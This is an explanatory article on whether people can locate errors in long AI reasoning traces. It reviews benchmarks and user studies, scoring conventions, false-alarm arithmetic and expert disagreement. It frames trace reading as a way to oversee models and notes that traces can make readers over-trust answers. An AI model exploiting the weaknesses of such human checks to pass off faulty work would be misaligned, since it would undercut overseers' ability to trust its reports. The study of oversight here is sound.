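# Can human readers find the errors in long AI reasoning traces?

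## What counts as finding an error in a reasoning trace?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. In a typical trace, the model restates the problem, picks a method, calculates, checks a result and often starts over. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) says people might want to read traces to catch a model misbehaving early and to decide how far to trust its answer. Both uses depend on the reader being able to find where the working goes wrong. Most controlled experiments on this ability have used texts of only a few steps.

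Real traces are much longer. OpenAI tells developers that its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) on reasoning. It recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined when they start out. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,236 traces from early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The average trace had 4,418 tokens, perhaps 3,300 English words, and the longest had 13,246 tokens.

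Models also backtrack in their traces, which *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as revising or abandoning an earlier step, approach or calculation in favor of a new one. In a study by He and colleagues, human annotators judged about 68% of the models' reflections useless, meaning that they did not lead to the right answer, and 27% of the reasoning redundant. Those figures describe models from early 2025 and may not apply to current ones.

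A reader cannot treat every "wait" as a sign of failure, though, because correct traces also backtrack. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 traces that one small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. An early, isolated repair was often compatible with correct reasoning, while incorrect traces more often had serious backtracks that persisted and clustered late. Backtracking also makes traces harder to read. When Chen and colleagues gave nine experienced users a faulty trace to diagnose, four complained that they could not follow the reasoning from premises to conclusions.

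### What users get to see

Many readers never see the trace. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its hosted models and offers an optional summary instead, though it reports the number of hidden tokens and bills developers for them. Its open-weight gpt-oss models, which developers run on their own machines, do produce a readable raw trace, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to handle it.

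Anthropic describes the reasoning text that its Claude models return as a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", and many models return no reasoning text by default. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full trace, while a second model summarized the traces of the Claude 4 models. The documentation directed customers to the sales team in the rare cases where they needed the full text.

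The best overview of the other large providers is a March 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues. The table combines it with the two companies' later documentation.

| Provider | Developer interface | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (hosted models) | summary on request | summary |
| Anthropic | summary, or nothing by default on many models | summary |
| Google | summary | summary |
| xAI | no readable trace | summary |
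| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | raw trace | raw trace |

Chen and colleagues list raw reasoning for Claude Opus 4 in the developer interface, but Anthropic's own account contradicts them, and Anthropic is the better authority on its own product. The other rows could have changed since March.

Whether readers see the raw trace or a summary matters for finding errors, because an error in one may not appear in the other. Chen and colleagues note that a step-by-step check still works on a detailed summary, but in less detail. Readers who want to audit the raw trace mostly have to use DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral or an open-weight model.

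### Steps, and four ways of finding an error

To say where a trace goes wrong, someone must first divide it into steps, units that a judge can call right or wrong. Researchers define these steps differently. Chen and colleagues treat each sentence as a step, which gave between 28 and 154 steps in the 13 traces on which they tested their error-finding software. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use paragraphs in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. They found the models' own paragraph breaks too uneven, so they deleted them and had another language model insert new ones at logical points. Their solutions average five to nine steps. He and colleagues group paragraphs into sections, each covering one subtask, and count 16 in the average trace. Each section is therefore about 275 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph.

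Even once the steps are fixed, a reader can "find" an error in several senses. The weakest is detection, which means correctly saying that the trace contains an error without saying where. Localization means naming the step where the error occurs, and in most step-level benchmarks the task is to name the first wrong step. Even a strong judge can be much better at detection than at localization. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had language models check 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, with about nine steps each. GPT-5 scored 89.5 out of 100 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones and 69.7 at naming the first wrong step.

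Explaining an error is a stricter standard than locating it, since a reader can pick the right line by luck or for a bad reason. He et al. required annotators to write an explanation and a correction for each faulty section. A first-error benchmark such as ProcessBench requires only a step number, so a lucky guess earns full credit.

An error in a trace often does not affect the final answer. Zheng and colleagues had experts inspect solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. These solutions are short, and the definition of error is broad. It covers miscalculation, invalid deduction and misused concepts, but also missing conditions and justifications, so some unknown share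 of the 51.8% may have gaps but no false statements. Even so, a correct answer to a hard problem is weak evidence that the steps contain no errors.

A long trace can also contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer because the model corrects the step later in the same trace. To judge the effect of such a self-corrected error, a reader has to keep reading, because the correction may come two lines or several pages later.

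### One trace, three scores

Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and 6 boxes of 25 pens, then gives away 48 pencils. How many items does it have left? A model writes eight steps:

1. The number of pencils is 14 × 12.
2. That equals 14 × 10 plus 14 × 2.
3. So there are 140 + 24 = 164 pencils.
4. After the gift, 164 − 48 = 116 pencils remain.
5. The pens number 6 × 25 = 150.
6. Wait, 14 × 2 is 28, so there were 168 pencils, and 168 − 48 = 120 remain.
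7. Pencils and pens together make 120 + 150 = 270.
8. The answer is 270.

The answer is right. Step 3 is wrong, step 4 subtracts correctly from a wrong number, and step 6 repairs both.

If only the first error counts, the correct answer is only "step 3". (ProcessBench numbers steps from zero, so its label would be 2; a trace without errors gets −1.) Zheng and colleagues chose this target because it is debatable whether later steps count as errors. Step 4, for example, has valid arithmetic but a false result.

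A stricter convention counts every affected step. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) states it as two rules. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on a mistake is also incorrect, and under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or takes a fresh, error-free approach is correct. By these rules, steps 3 and 4 are wrong and the other six are right. Pandit and colleagues also count a step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. Yang and colleagues wrote their rules in response to a cruder practice in training data, which assumes that everything after the first error is wrong. Here, that would mark steps 5 to 8 as wrong, including the correct answer.

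The third convention uses larger sections as units. If steps 1 to 4 form a section on pencils, step 5 a section on pens, and steps 6 to 8 a section containing the repair and conclusion, then only the pencil section is wrong.

Suppose Ana and Ben both read this trace. Ana marks step 4 because she saw that 116 should be 120. Ben marks step 4 too, along with step 6, where the sudden "wait" made him suspicious. Precision is the share of the units a reader marked that are actually wrong, and recall is the share of all the wrong units that the reader marked.

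| Convention | Wrong units | Ana (step 4) | Ben (steps 4 and 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error only | step 3 | miss | miss |
| Every affected step | steps 3 and 4 | precision 1, recall ½ | precision ½, recall ½ |
| Sections | steps 1–4 | precision 1, recall 1 | precision ½, recall 1 |

Ana's single reply counts as a failure, a half success or a perfect score, depending on the scoring convention. Comparing studies that report "the share of errors found" therefore requires knowing which convention each one used. For this reason, *MPBench* (2025) sets finding the first error and finding all errors as separate tasks.

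A third reader might say the trace has no error worth reporting, since the model fixed it. Researchers also disagree about whether he is right. Under the labeling instructions in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a step is incorrect if later reasoning had to correct a flaw in it, even when the final answer is right, so he missed an error. *AbductionBench* (2026) counts contradictions that the model never resolves separately from mistakes that it recognizes and corrects. This trace scores zero on the first count, which gives his view some support.

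### Hits, false alarms and F1

Four quantities recur in studies of human readers and of step verifiers, automated systems that judge traces step by step. The unit judged can be a step, a section or a whole trace.

- Hit rate, or recall: wrong units marked ÷ all wrong units.
- False-alarm rate: correct units marked ÷ all correct units.
- Precision: wrong units marked ÷ all units marked.
- F1 in its ordinary form: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

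A hit rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone finds errors, because anyone can reach 100% by marking everything. Suppose two readers check the same 200 traces, 20 of them faulty, and each flags 16 of the 20, a hit rate of 80%. The first has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so she also flags 9 of the 180 sound traces, and 64% of her 25 flags are right. The second has a false-alarm rate of 30%, so he also flags 54 sound traces, and only 23% of his 70 flags are right. People who have to check his flags will soon stop doing so. Precision, the share of flags that are right, also depends on prevalence, the share of traces that are faulty. If 100 of the 200 traces were faulty, the second reader's precision would rise to 73% with no gain in skill.

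When every affected step counts as an error, one false alarm can lead to many more. On one trace of 154 statements, the software of Chen and colleagues marked every wrong statement, a recall of 1.00, but about 19 out of 20 of its marks fell on correct statements, a precision of 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute most of these false marks to a single early statement that the software wrongly flagged, after which it also flagged the statements that depended on it.

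It is also important to check what a recall figure measures, because it can be the share of correct steps accepted rather than the share of errors found. In a test by Yang and colleagues, one process reward model (a model trained to score each step for correctness) had a recall of 0.994 on correct steps but tended to accept wrong steps too.

First-error benchmarks use "F1" for something else again. Let *a* be accuracy on traces that contain an error, where only the exact first wrong step counts, and *b* accuracy on correct traces, where the right reply is that there is no error. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

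F1 = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9 this gives 1.08 ÷ 1.5 = 0.72, a little under the plain average of 0.75. The penalty grows as the gap between the two accuracies widens. A judge who reports an error in every trace, and always names the right step when there is one, has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives a plain average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0. Zheng and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for that reason, to balance being too critical against missing errors. Pandit and colleagues report the same quantity as "balanced F1", and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses it. For long traces, He and colleagues report the ordinary F1 for faulty sections, computed for each trace and then averaged, so a 0.40 there is not equivalent to a 0.40 on ProcessBench.

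Length also changes the meaning of *a*. A reader who guesses at random which step is wrong is right one time in eight on the pencil problem, and less than one time in a hundred on a trace of 154 sentences with a single first error.

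## How often do people find the wrong step in a short trace?

To measure how often people find the wrong step, researchers need traces with errors in known places. The simplest way to make one is to take a correct solution and make one step wrong. Two recent experiments asked students to find the wrong step in solutions altered this way, which had roughly four to seven steps. When the solutions were shown as plain step-by-step text, students named the exact step in 66.1% of cases in one experiment and 95.5% in the other. Part of that gap may come from the two papers using different denominators, but part of it is real.

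### Ten grade-school problems each

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and dropped four whose times were unusually short or long, leaving 125. All the students had completed at least one mathematics course beyond high school. In a classroom, each student read ten solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K and marked each one correct or incorrect. A student who chose "incorrect" also had to type the faulty step into a text box. The students had no time limit but could not go back and change an answer.

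The solutions had four to seven steps. Zhou and colleagues picked that range because errors in shorter solutions might be trivial to find, while longer ones might overburden the students. One problem, for example, asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The room measures 60 by 120 inches, or 5 by 10 feet, so the answer is 50.

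The errors came from an existing dataset that sorts them into nine types. In the tile problem, they could look like this:

| Error type | A possible wrong step |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 5 × 10 = 55 |
| Counting | counts 11 tiles along the width |
| Context value (a number misread from the problem) | each tile is 8 inches wide |
| Contradictory step | the width is 5 feet, and two lines later it is 6 |
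| Missing step | gives the area without ever working out the length |
| Hallucination (an invented fact) | subtracts 8 square feet for a bathtub |
| Unit conversion | 60 inches = 6 feet |
| Operator | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Formula confusion | 2 × (5 + 10) = 30, which is the perimeter |

Each student saw all ten solutions in one randomly assigned format, either plain text or one of three interactive layouts. The plain-text readers judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and took 64.7 seconds per problem on average, or between 9 and 16 seconds per step.

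The 73.5% is accuracy over all ten solutions, although the paper's abstract calls it an error detection rate. It is hard to interpret because nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong, one for each error type. (The full pool of 500 solutions had the same proportions.) A student who marked all ten "incorrect" without reading them would have scored 90%, which is higher than both the plain-text readers' score and the 85.6% average for the best interactive layout.

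The students scored below 90% because they accepted solutions that contained errors. The overall figure puts limits on how many. If *h* is the share of the nine wrong solutions that the average reader flagged, and *c* is the share of readers who accepted the one correct solution, then

9*h* + *c* = 7.35

Since *c* is between 0 and 1, *h* is between 71% and 82%, so plain-text readers judged between 18% and 29% of the faulty solutions to be correct. These readers were undergraduates checking arithmetic meant for grades 3 to 8. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but argue that checking a solution is a different task from solving the problem. The result partly supports this, because the students could presumably have solved these problems themselves, yet they missed about a quarter of the errors.

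The paper does not make clear whether the 66.1% localization figure is a share of all faulty solutions or only of those that students had flagged. If it covers all faulty solutions, students found the wrong step in about two out of three, and once they noticed an error they usually knew where it was. If it covers only the flagged ones, they found the wrong step in 47% to 54% of all faulty solutions. Students typed a step only after judging a solution incorrect, which fits the second interpretation slightly better. Either way, they did far better than chance, since a random pick among four to seven steps is right 14% to 25% of the time.

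Zhou and colleagues do not give the size of each group, but if the four groups were roughly equal, the 73.5% comes from about 310 judgements by about 31 students. If those judgements were independent, the 95% interval (the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well) would run from 68% to 78%. The real interval is wider, because each student made ten judgements and these are not independent. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because each student saw only one correct solution.

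The significance tests also need some caution, because the paper reports the same test statistic and p-value (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judging solutions, locating errors and time taken. Three different measures are unlikely to produce identical statistics, so at least two of the three results are probably copying errors. The averages may be fine.

With the interactive layouts, which included a flow diagram and a step-through version of the text, students named the exact wrong step in 79% to 85% of cases. The reasoning was the same, so plain text probably made some errors harder to find than necessary. Unlike plain text, though, the layouts also put a summary of the problem's numbers beside the solution and matched values by color, so a reader checking whether a tile is really 6 inches wide had the number in view.

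### One problem in six versions

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, ran a smaller experiment and got a much higher figure. They recruited through course announcements at Oregon State University and accepted any adult who read English comfortably. Of the 64 people who began, 13 dropped out and one finished too late, which left 50.

The problems came from GSM8K again, BBH (logic, date and arithmetic puzzles), and HotPotQA (factual questions that require combining information from several passages). GPT-5 answered each problem in six formats, including ordinary step-by-step reasoning (the plain format), a direct answer, a plan followed by a solution, and a series of subproblems. Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 got right in all six formats. The traces averaged 3.8 steps.

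They then planted a single error in some of the traces and checked each one by hand. The error was either an incorrect calculation or an incorrect premise, meaning a fact or assumption that contradicts the problem or an earlier step. Each participant judged one problem in all six formats, in random order, and only some of the versions contained an error. For each version, participants could choose "no error", a particular step or "I cannot determine".

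Each person judged only one plain-text trace for errors. The trace was faulty for 24 people and sound for 26. Of the 24 with a faulty trace, 22 flagged an error and 21 identified the faulty step. The published localization rate of 95.5% is 21 out of 22, so it leaves out the two people who missed the error. Including them, the rate was 21 out of 24, or 88%. Two of the 26 people with a sound trace raised a false alarm, a rate of 7.7% with a 95% interval from 2% to 24%.

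The table gives the counts for all six formats. The intervals refer to the share of all faulty traces.

| Format | Right step, when the reader named one | Right step, of all faulty traces | 95% interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 21/22 (95.5%) | 21/24 (88%) | 69–96% | 2/26 (7.7%) |
| Series of subproblems | 19/21 (90.5%) | 19/26 (73%) | 54–86% | 5/24 (20.8%) |
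| Several sampled solutions | 30/41 (73.2%) | 30/46 (65%) | 51–77% | 13/104 (12.5%) |
| Direct answer | 15/25 (60.0%) | 15/26 (58%) | 39–74% | 3/24 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then solution | 12/21 (57.1%) | 12/24 (50%) | 31–69% | 5/26 (19.2%) |
| Reusable template | 12/23 (52.2%) | 12/27 (44%) | 28–63% | 4/23 (17.4%) |

People identified the wrong step most often in plain text, but they were no better at detecting that a plain-text trace contained an error. They flagged 92% of the faulty traces in plain text, the lowest rate of any format, though the highest was only 96%. Across all formats, they flagged 163 of 173 faulty traces but named the right step in only 109, or 63%. People can evidently notice an error in a four-step text and still point to the wrong line. Some of those wrong answers may be near misses, like Ana's in the pencil problem.

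The gap between plain text and the plan-then-solution format, 21 against 12 out of 24, is hard to attribute to chance. The false-alarm comparison is much weaker evidence. Lim and colleagues note that the false-alarm rate for subproblems was about 2.7 times the rate for plain text, but those rates come from 5 people and 2 people, so one or two different answers would change the ratio substantially. They also point out that each format needed its own prompt, so the traces differed in length, wording and detail as well as in structure.

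To test whether people understood the error, the experiment also had participants who named a step choose the kind of fault from a list, with options such as an incorrect calculation or an incorrect assumption. Of the 24 people given a faulty trace in plain text, 22 noticed an error and 21 found the wrong step, but only 10 of those 21 picked the right kind of fault. The list may partly explain this, because a wrong number can look like bad arithmetic to one reader and a bad assumption to another.

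### Why the plain-text results differ

The gap remains when the two experiments are compared on overall accuracy, a measure available for both. On plain text, 46 of the 50 people tested by Lim and colleagues (92%, with an interval from 81% to 97%) judged the trace correctly, compared with 73.5% for the students tested by Zhou and colleagues. The experiments used different mixes of right and wrong traces, but this does not explain the gap. The 50 people were about equally accurate on both kinds, so they would have scored about 92% on any mix, provided that the mix did not change how they read. Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation.

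The 66.1% for locating the error has no stated denominator. If it is a share of flagged solutions only, it should be compared with the published 95.5%, a gap of 29 points. If it is a share of all faulty solutions, it should be compared with 88%, which reduces the gap to 22 points.

The most important difference is probably the number of faulty texts. Lim and colleagues planted errors in three problems from each collection, but for HotPotQA only in two of the structured formats. So every faulty plain-text trace came from one of six problems, three from GSM8K and three from BBH. If those six errors were obvious, the result would be close to 100% however many people took part. The interval of 69% to 96% accounts for the small number of readers but not for the small number of texts. Zhou and colleagues drew on 450 faulty solutions, so a few easy ones could hardly have changed their average.

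The people in the smaller experiment could also compare versions of the same problem. If one version of the pencil problem gets 120 pencils and another gets 116, the reader knows that one of them is wrong and can compare them line by line to find where they differ. The answers probably differed fairly often, because 21 of the 22 people who flagged the plain-text error said that it affected the final answer. The random order limited this benefit, since some people saw the plain version first and had nothing to compare it with. The students who read ten different problems couldn't make this comparison, and neither can a person who asks a model one question and gets one trace.

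The two experiments also differ in the types of error they tested. Seven of the nine types in the larger experiment have no category of their own in the smaller one, although some, such as a misread number, would count there as an incorrect premise. In the smaller experiment, a missing step was on the list of faults only as a distractor, so nobody had to notice one.

The low false-alarm rate has a similar weakness. Plain-text traces for HotPotQA were always sound, so everyone assigned to that collection is among the 26 people who saw a sound trace. If the 50 people were split evenly among the three collections, about 17 of those 26 saw answers to factual questions, and only about nine saw arithmetic or logic. The false-alarm rate would then mostly reflect factual questions, which the hit rate doesn't cover.

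Smaller differences may also have contributed to the gap in scores. The traces written by GPT-5 were a little shorter, so people had fewer steps to choose from, and they picked a step from a list instead of typing it. Differences in expertise are a less likely cause, because both groups were recruited through university classes, and only the lower-scoring group had to have taken mathematics beyond high school. The dropouts could matter if the 13 people who gave up were the least careful readers.

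The two experiments differ in all of these factors at once, so their results can't show how much each one contributed. The larger experiment gives the better estimate for a person who reads a single short solution with nothing beside it, even though its denominator is unclear, and the 95.5% is closer to a best case.

Even the lower figure may be too high for everyday use, because the students had been asked to name the faulty step, while someone using a model may only skim the trace to decide whether to use the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered…* (2026) tested whether people accept a model's answer, and found that reasoning traces made them more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Seeing one argument for the answer and one against it did help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The study didn't test whether people could find the faulty step, so its results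 can't be compared with the percentages above.

All these findings are limited by the short length of the texts. Four to seven steps fit on part of a page, and a reader can check them all in about a minute without losing track of the problem. The experiments show how well people judge steps they have read, but not how many steps they would read in a trace of several thousand tokens, or whether they would remember on the last page the assumptions made on the first.

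### Which errors do people find most easily?

There is little evidence on whether people find some types of error more easily than others. Zhou and colleagues chart accuracy for each of their nine error types, but they tested only whether the four formats differed within a type, and they found no significant difference for any of the nine. They did not test whether people find, say, calculation errors more often than missing steps. Each student saw one error of each type, so each plain-text bar in the chart is based on about 31 answers. A bar at 73% would have a confidence interval from roughly 56% to 86%, so only a large difference between two types would be clear. Lim and colleagues used two error types, but they report localization by format, not by type.

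Some errors are likely easier to find than others. A reader can catch 5 × 10 = 55 without looking at anything else. To catch a tile size that has changed from 6 inches to 8, the reader has to go back to the problem, and to catch a contradiction, to an earlier step. Catching a wrong formula also takes some knowledge. The arithmetic in 2 × (5 + 10) = 30 is correct, so the reader has to remember that the question asked for area and know that this formula gives the perimeter.

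Missing steps should be the hardest errors to locate, since every written line may be true. The correct location can also be unclear. If a solution never works out the length of the room, one reader may name the step where the length should have appeared, and another may name the later step that depends on it. Only one of these answers will match the scoring key, so some of the misses on this type of error may be due to the key rather than the reader.

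## What changes when a trace runs to thousands of tokens?

A longer trace takes more time to read and contains more correct steps that a reader can mistake for errors. We can roughly estimate how large these two effects could be, although the rates we use come from short texts or from assumptions.

### Reading time

A trace of 10,000 tokens is well within the range that OpenAI gives for its models. At three English words to four tokens, that is about 7,500 words. Someone who reads 200 to 300 words a minute, an assumed range for ordinary prose, needs 25 to 38 minutes to read it once. Formulas and code would slow most people down further.

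Checking takes longer than reading. The students tested by Zhou and colleagues spent 9 to 16 seconds per step on grade-school solutions. At that pace, a 10,000-token trace with 200 steps of 50 tokens each would take 30 to 53 minutes. The specialists who graded olympiad solutions for Pandit and colleagues needed 90 minutes for about nine steps, or nearly ten minutes per step, and at that rate 200 steps would take 32 hours. Steps in an olympiad proof are probably longer than 50 tokens, so 32 hours is an extreme figure, but the estimate still depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem.

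Chen and colleagues divided 13 long traces into 2,030 sentences and found a checkable claim in only 1,171 of them. The others did things like announce a plan or comment on progress. The average trace had 156 sentences, 90 of them checkable, but a reader still has to read the other 66 to find out that they contain nothing to check.

### False alarms

Suppose a trace has 200 steps and one of them is wrong. The reader catches a wrong step 90% of the time and marks only 1% of correct steps by mistake. Over many such traces, she averages 0.9 correct flags and 199 × 0.01 = 1.99 false alarms per trace, so the share of her flags that are right is

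0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1.99) = 31%

On eight-step traces with one error each, 93% of the same reader's flags would be right. The table shows what happens as the trace gets longer but her skill at judging a single step stays the same.

| Steps in the trace | Expected false alarms | Flags that are right | First flag falls on the error | Sound trace wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.07 | 93% | 87% | 8% |
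| 50 | 0.49 | 65% | 71% | 39% |
| 200 | 1.99 | 31% | 39% | 87% |

The fourth column corresponds to scoring by first error. To get credit for an error at step *k*, the reader must pass the *k* − 1 correct steps before it without a false alarm and then catch the error itself. With a hit rate *h*, a false-alarm rate *f* and an error that is equally likely to be at any of *n* steps, the chance is

*h* × (1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ) ÷ (*nf*)

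A reader who catches nine errors in ten could therefore score 39% at finding the first error in long traces. For 93% of her flags to be right on a 200-step trace, she could wrongly flag only about 0.035% of the correct steps, or one in 2,800.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step may be too low. Lim and colleagues found a rate of 7.7% on plain-text traces of about four steps, or about 2% per step. At 2%, the reader of a 200-step trace would raise four false alarms on average, and only 18% of her flags would be right. But the 7.7% comes from only two people's mistakes, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

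The last two columns of the table assume that the reader judges each step independently. The expected number of false alarms and the 31% don't need this assumption, because averages add up the same way whether or not the judgements are linked. In practice they are linked, because one false alarm can lead to others on the steps that depend on it. These follow-on false alarms made up 44% of all false alarms from Chen and colleagues' software. If a reader's false alarms came in runs of ten, an average of two per trace would mean one run in every five traces. She would then wrongly flag about 18% of sound traces instead of 87%, but each wrongly flagged trace would have ten false alarms.

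Links between steps can also help. A wrong number often leads to an odd result later, which sends the reader back to look for the cause. Models also often repeat a calculation, which gives her a second chance to notice the mistake. She can also recheck her flags. If a second look removed half of the false alarms and none of the correct flags, 47% of the remaining flags would be right.

A bigger weakness of the arithmetic is that it assumes both rates are the same for traces of every length. If people miss more errors when a step depends on something they read many pages earlier, the table is too optimistic about long traces.

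### How experts label long reasoning

Benchmarks for step verifiers need trusted labels, so their makers have had to pay specialists to read model-written reasoning closely. Their labeling methods show how much work it takes to produce labels that other researchers will accept.

Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators for Hard2Verify, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each of the 200 solutions went through one round of grading and three rounds of review. Grading took 90 minutes on average and review took 63, and the longest solution took up to four hours. The 63 minutes probably cover all three reviews together, because the two averages then add up to 510 hours for the whole set, and the paper reports "over 500 hours".

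The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. They still needed a long time, partly because the rules required them to do work that the model had left out. If a solution said that the second case followed by a similar argument, for example, the annotator had to confirm that it did. In one solution, they noticed that a proof by cases had skipped a branch in which a certain integer was even.

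These texts were also easier to read than raw traces. Pandit and colleagues asked the models for exam-style proofs in marked steps and discarded solutions that had only a few long, dense steps. The 90 minutes is therefore the time it takes to check difficult mathematics in a tidy form, without having to follow abandoned attempts and corrections.

He et al. did label raw traces, for a benchmark called DeltaBench, but they judged sections instead of individual steps. The traces had so many steps that judging each one would have been very difficult for the annotators, and many steps added little to the reasoning. The researchers first split each trace at its blank lines, then GPT-4 grouped the pieces into sections and briefly summarized each one. Any section with more than 50 steps was divided further. The annotators first judged the question and the model's final answer, then went through the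 sections one at a time, recording whether each was correct and useful, whether it changed strategy and whether it reflected on earlier work.

Grouping steps into sections cuts the number of verdicts from perhaps 200 to 16, but that alone doesn't solve the false-alarm problem. If the reader from the arithmetic above still judges each step separately and rejects a section when any step in it looks wrong, her false-alarm rate per section rises to about 12%. Only about a third of the sections she flags then contain the error. Sections help if they let the reader judge a subtask as a whole, for instance by checking its result another way.

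The annotators mostly held master's degrees or doctorates in the subject of the trace. Each trace had three annotators and two reviewers, and five more people made spot checks across the set. The cost was about $15 per trace, which comes to $3 per person if it covers the annotators and reviewers, for a text that takes 11 to 17 minutes to read once. He and colleagues had some annotators label the same traces, calculated a consistency rate, and required revisions when it was too low. They don't publish the rate, so there is no way to tell how often trained people agreed on which sections of a long trace were wrong.

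The DeltaBench annotators also had an advantage over ordinary readers, because they usually knew that a trace had gone wrong before they started looking for the error. He et al. had selected traces that automated checks found to end in a wrong answer, and the annotators judged the final answer first. Their labels leave out some errors that the model later corrected, according to Chen et al., who relabeled 13 of the traces sentence by sentence to include them. Ten people, nine with PhDs, shared that work, and one of the researchers settled any disagreements that remained after discussion.

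A third project, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), published counts showing how often its experts disagreed. It assembled five datasets of model- and human-written solutions with expert notes on their errors. For three of the datasets, covering mathematics, science and code, a language model inserted an error into a sound solution, and people or tests then confirmed it. This takes less work than searching for natural errors because the error's location is known from the start.

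For the other two, experts had to find the errors themselves. One contains medical exam questions, mostly chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong. Two clinicians answered each question and evaluated GPT-4's explanation, which took them a median of 29 minutes. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician gave the official answer. Recchia and colleagues marked those questions as unreliable because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the answer key were wrong, or whether British and American practice differed.

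The other, called CELS, has 452 arguments written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The arguments average 11 sentences, far shorter than a reasoning trace. At least two specialists checked every sentence and marked any that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously flawed. They could use the internet, and some asked colleagues for a second opinion.

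| Domain | Reviewers | Sentences | Flagged by nobody | Flagged by one | Flagged by two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 3 | 268 | 119 | 45 | 104 |
| Evidence law | 3 | 254 | 104 | 58 | 92 |
| Lojban | 2 | 1,938 | 528 | 308 | 1,102 |
| Surgical medicine | 2 | 2,383 | 1,306 | 479 | 598 |

### What disagreement between experts says about a single reader

The two surgical reviewers disagreed about 479 of 2,383 sentences, or one in five. Of the 1,077 sentences that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only 56%. If one reviewer's flags served as the answer key for the other's, the score would be

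F1 = 2 × 598 ÷ (2 × 598 + 479) = 0.71

The result is the same whichever reviewer provides the key. For Lojban, where formal rules settle more of the questions, it is 0.88.

The level of agreement also limits how accurate the reviewers can be. If every sentence is either sound or flawed, one of the two surgical reviewers was wrong about each of the 479 disputed sentences. Their combined error rate was therefore at least 10% (479 mistakes in 4,766 judgements), and it may be higher because both could have made the same mistake. By comparison, the reader in the false-alarm example makes only about two mistakes per 200 steps, or 1%, counting both misses and false alarms.

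The 10% does not apply directly to mathematics, however. The two surgical reviewers, a surgical resident and a general practitioner, had different knowledge. Whether a sentence is "misleading" is also a matter of degree, unlike whether a sum is wrong. Half of the arguments defended the wrong answer, so the reviewers saw many more doubtful sentences than they would in a typical trace. The resident was allowed to see the other reviewer's conclusions on five of the 55 surgical questions, which creates a small bias in the opposite direction.

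Some disagreements come from different standards, and more careful reading wouldn't remove them. The second Lojban reviewer objected to 18 of the 48 questions because both possible answers broke certain rules of sentence construction. The first reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking such a rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. Readers of a mathematical trace could disagree in a similar way if one accepts a claim as obvious and another wants a proof.

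Disagreement was rarer for code. Two programmers judged whether each of about 650 short programs solved its problem, and had to support each verdict with test cases. Recchia and colleagues needed a third expert for 32 programs, about 5%, either because the two disagreed or because both contradicted the original label. But judging a whole program is easier than finding the faulty line, and a programmer can run the code to check the verdict.

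These projects all used more than one reader for the errors that experts had to find, perhaps because a second reader can help rule out false alarms. Two readers might each have a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, with unrelated mistakes. If they kept only the steps that both had flagged, they would average 0.81 correct flags and 0.02 false alarms per 200-step trace with one error. About 98% of their joint flags would be right, compared with 31% for one reader, but they would miss 19% of the errors instead of 10%. Real readers tend to make mistakes on the same passages, so the actual gain would be smaller.

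### What readers say about long traces

Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users online before designing their tool. The users were aged 21 to 31, and most were researchers or engineers. They rated their familiarity with reasoning models at 6.7 out of 7 on average, and eight said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. Each user tried to find the wrong steps in an example trace and what caused them, then answered questions about the experience.

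Several participants complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. One said that the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier", which suggests that he was struggling to keep a consistent account of the reasoning. The four who lost the connection between premises and conclusions had trouble where the model corrected itself, branched off or revised something it had said much earlier. Participants also lacked anything to check the steps against. One searched the web, and another compared the steps with personal knowledge and outside information.

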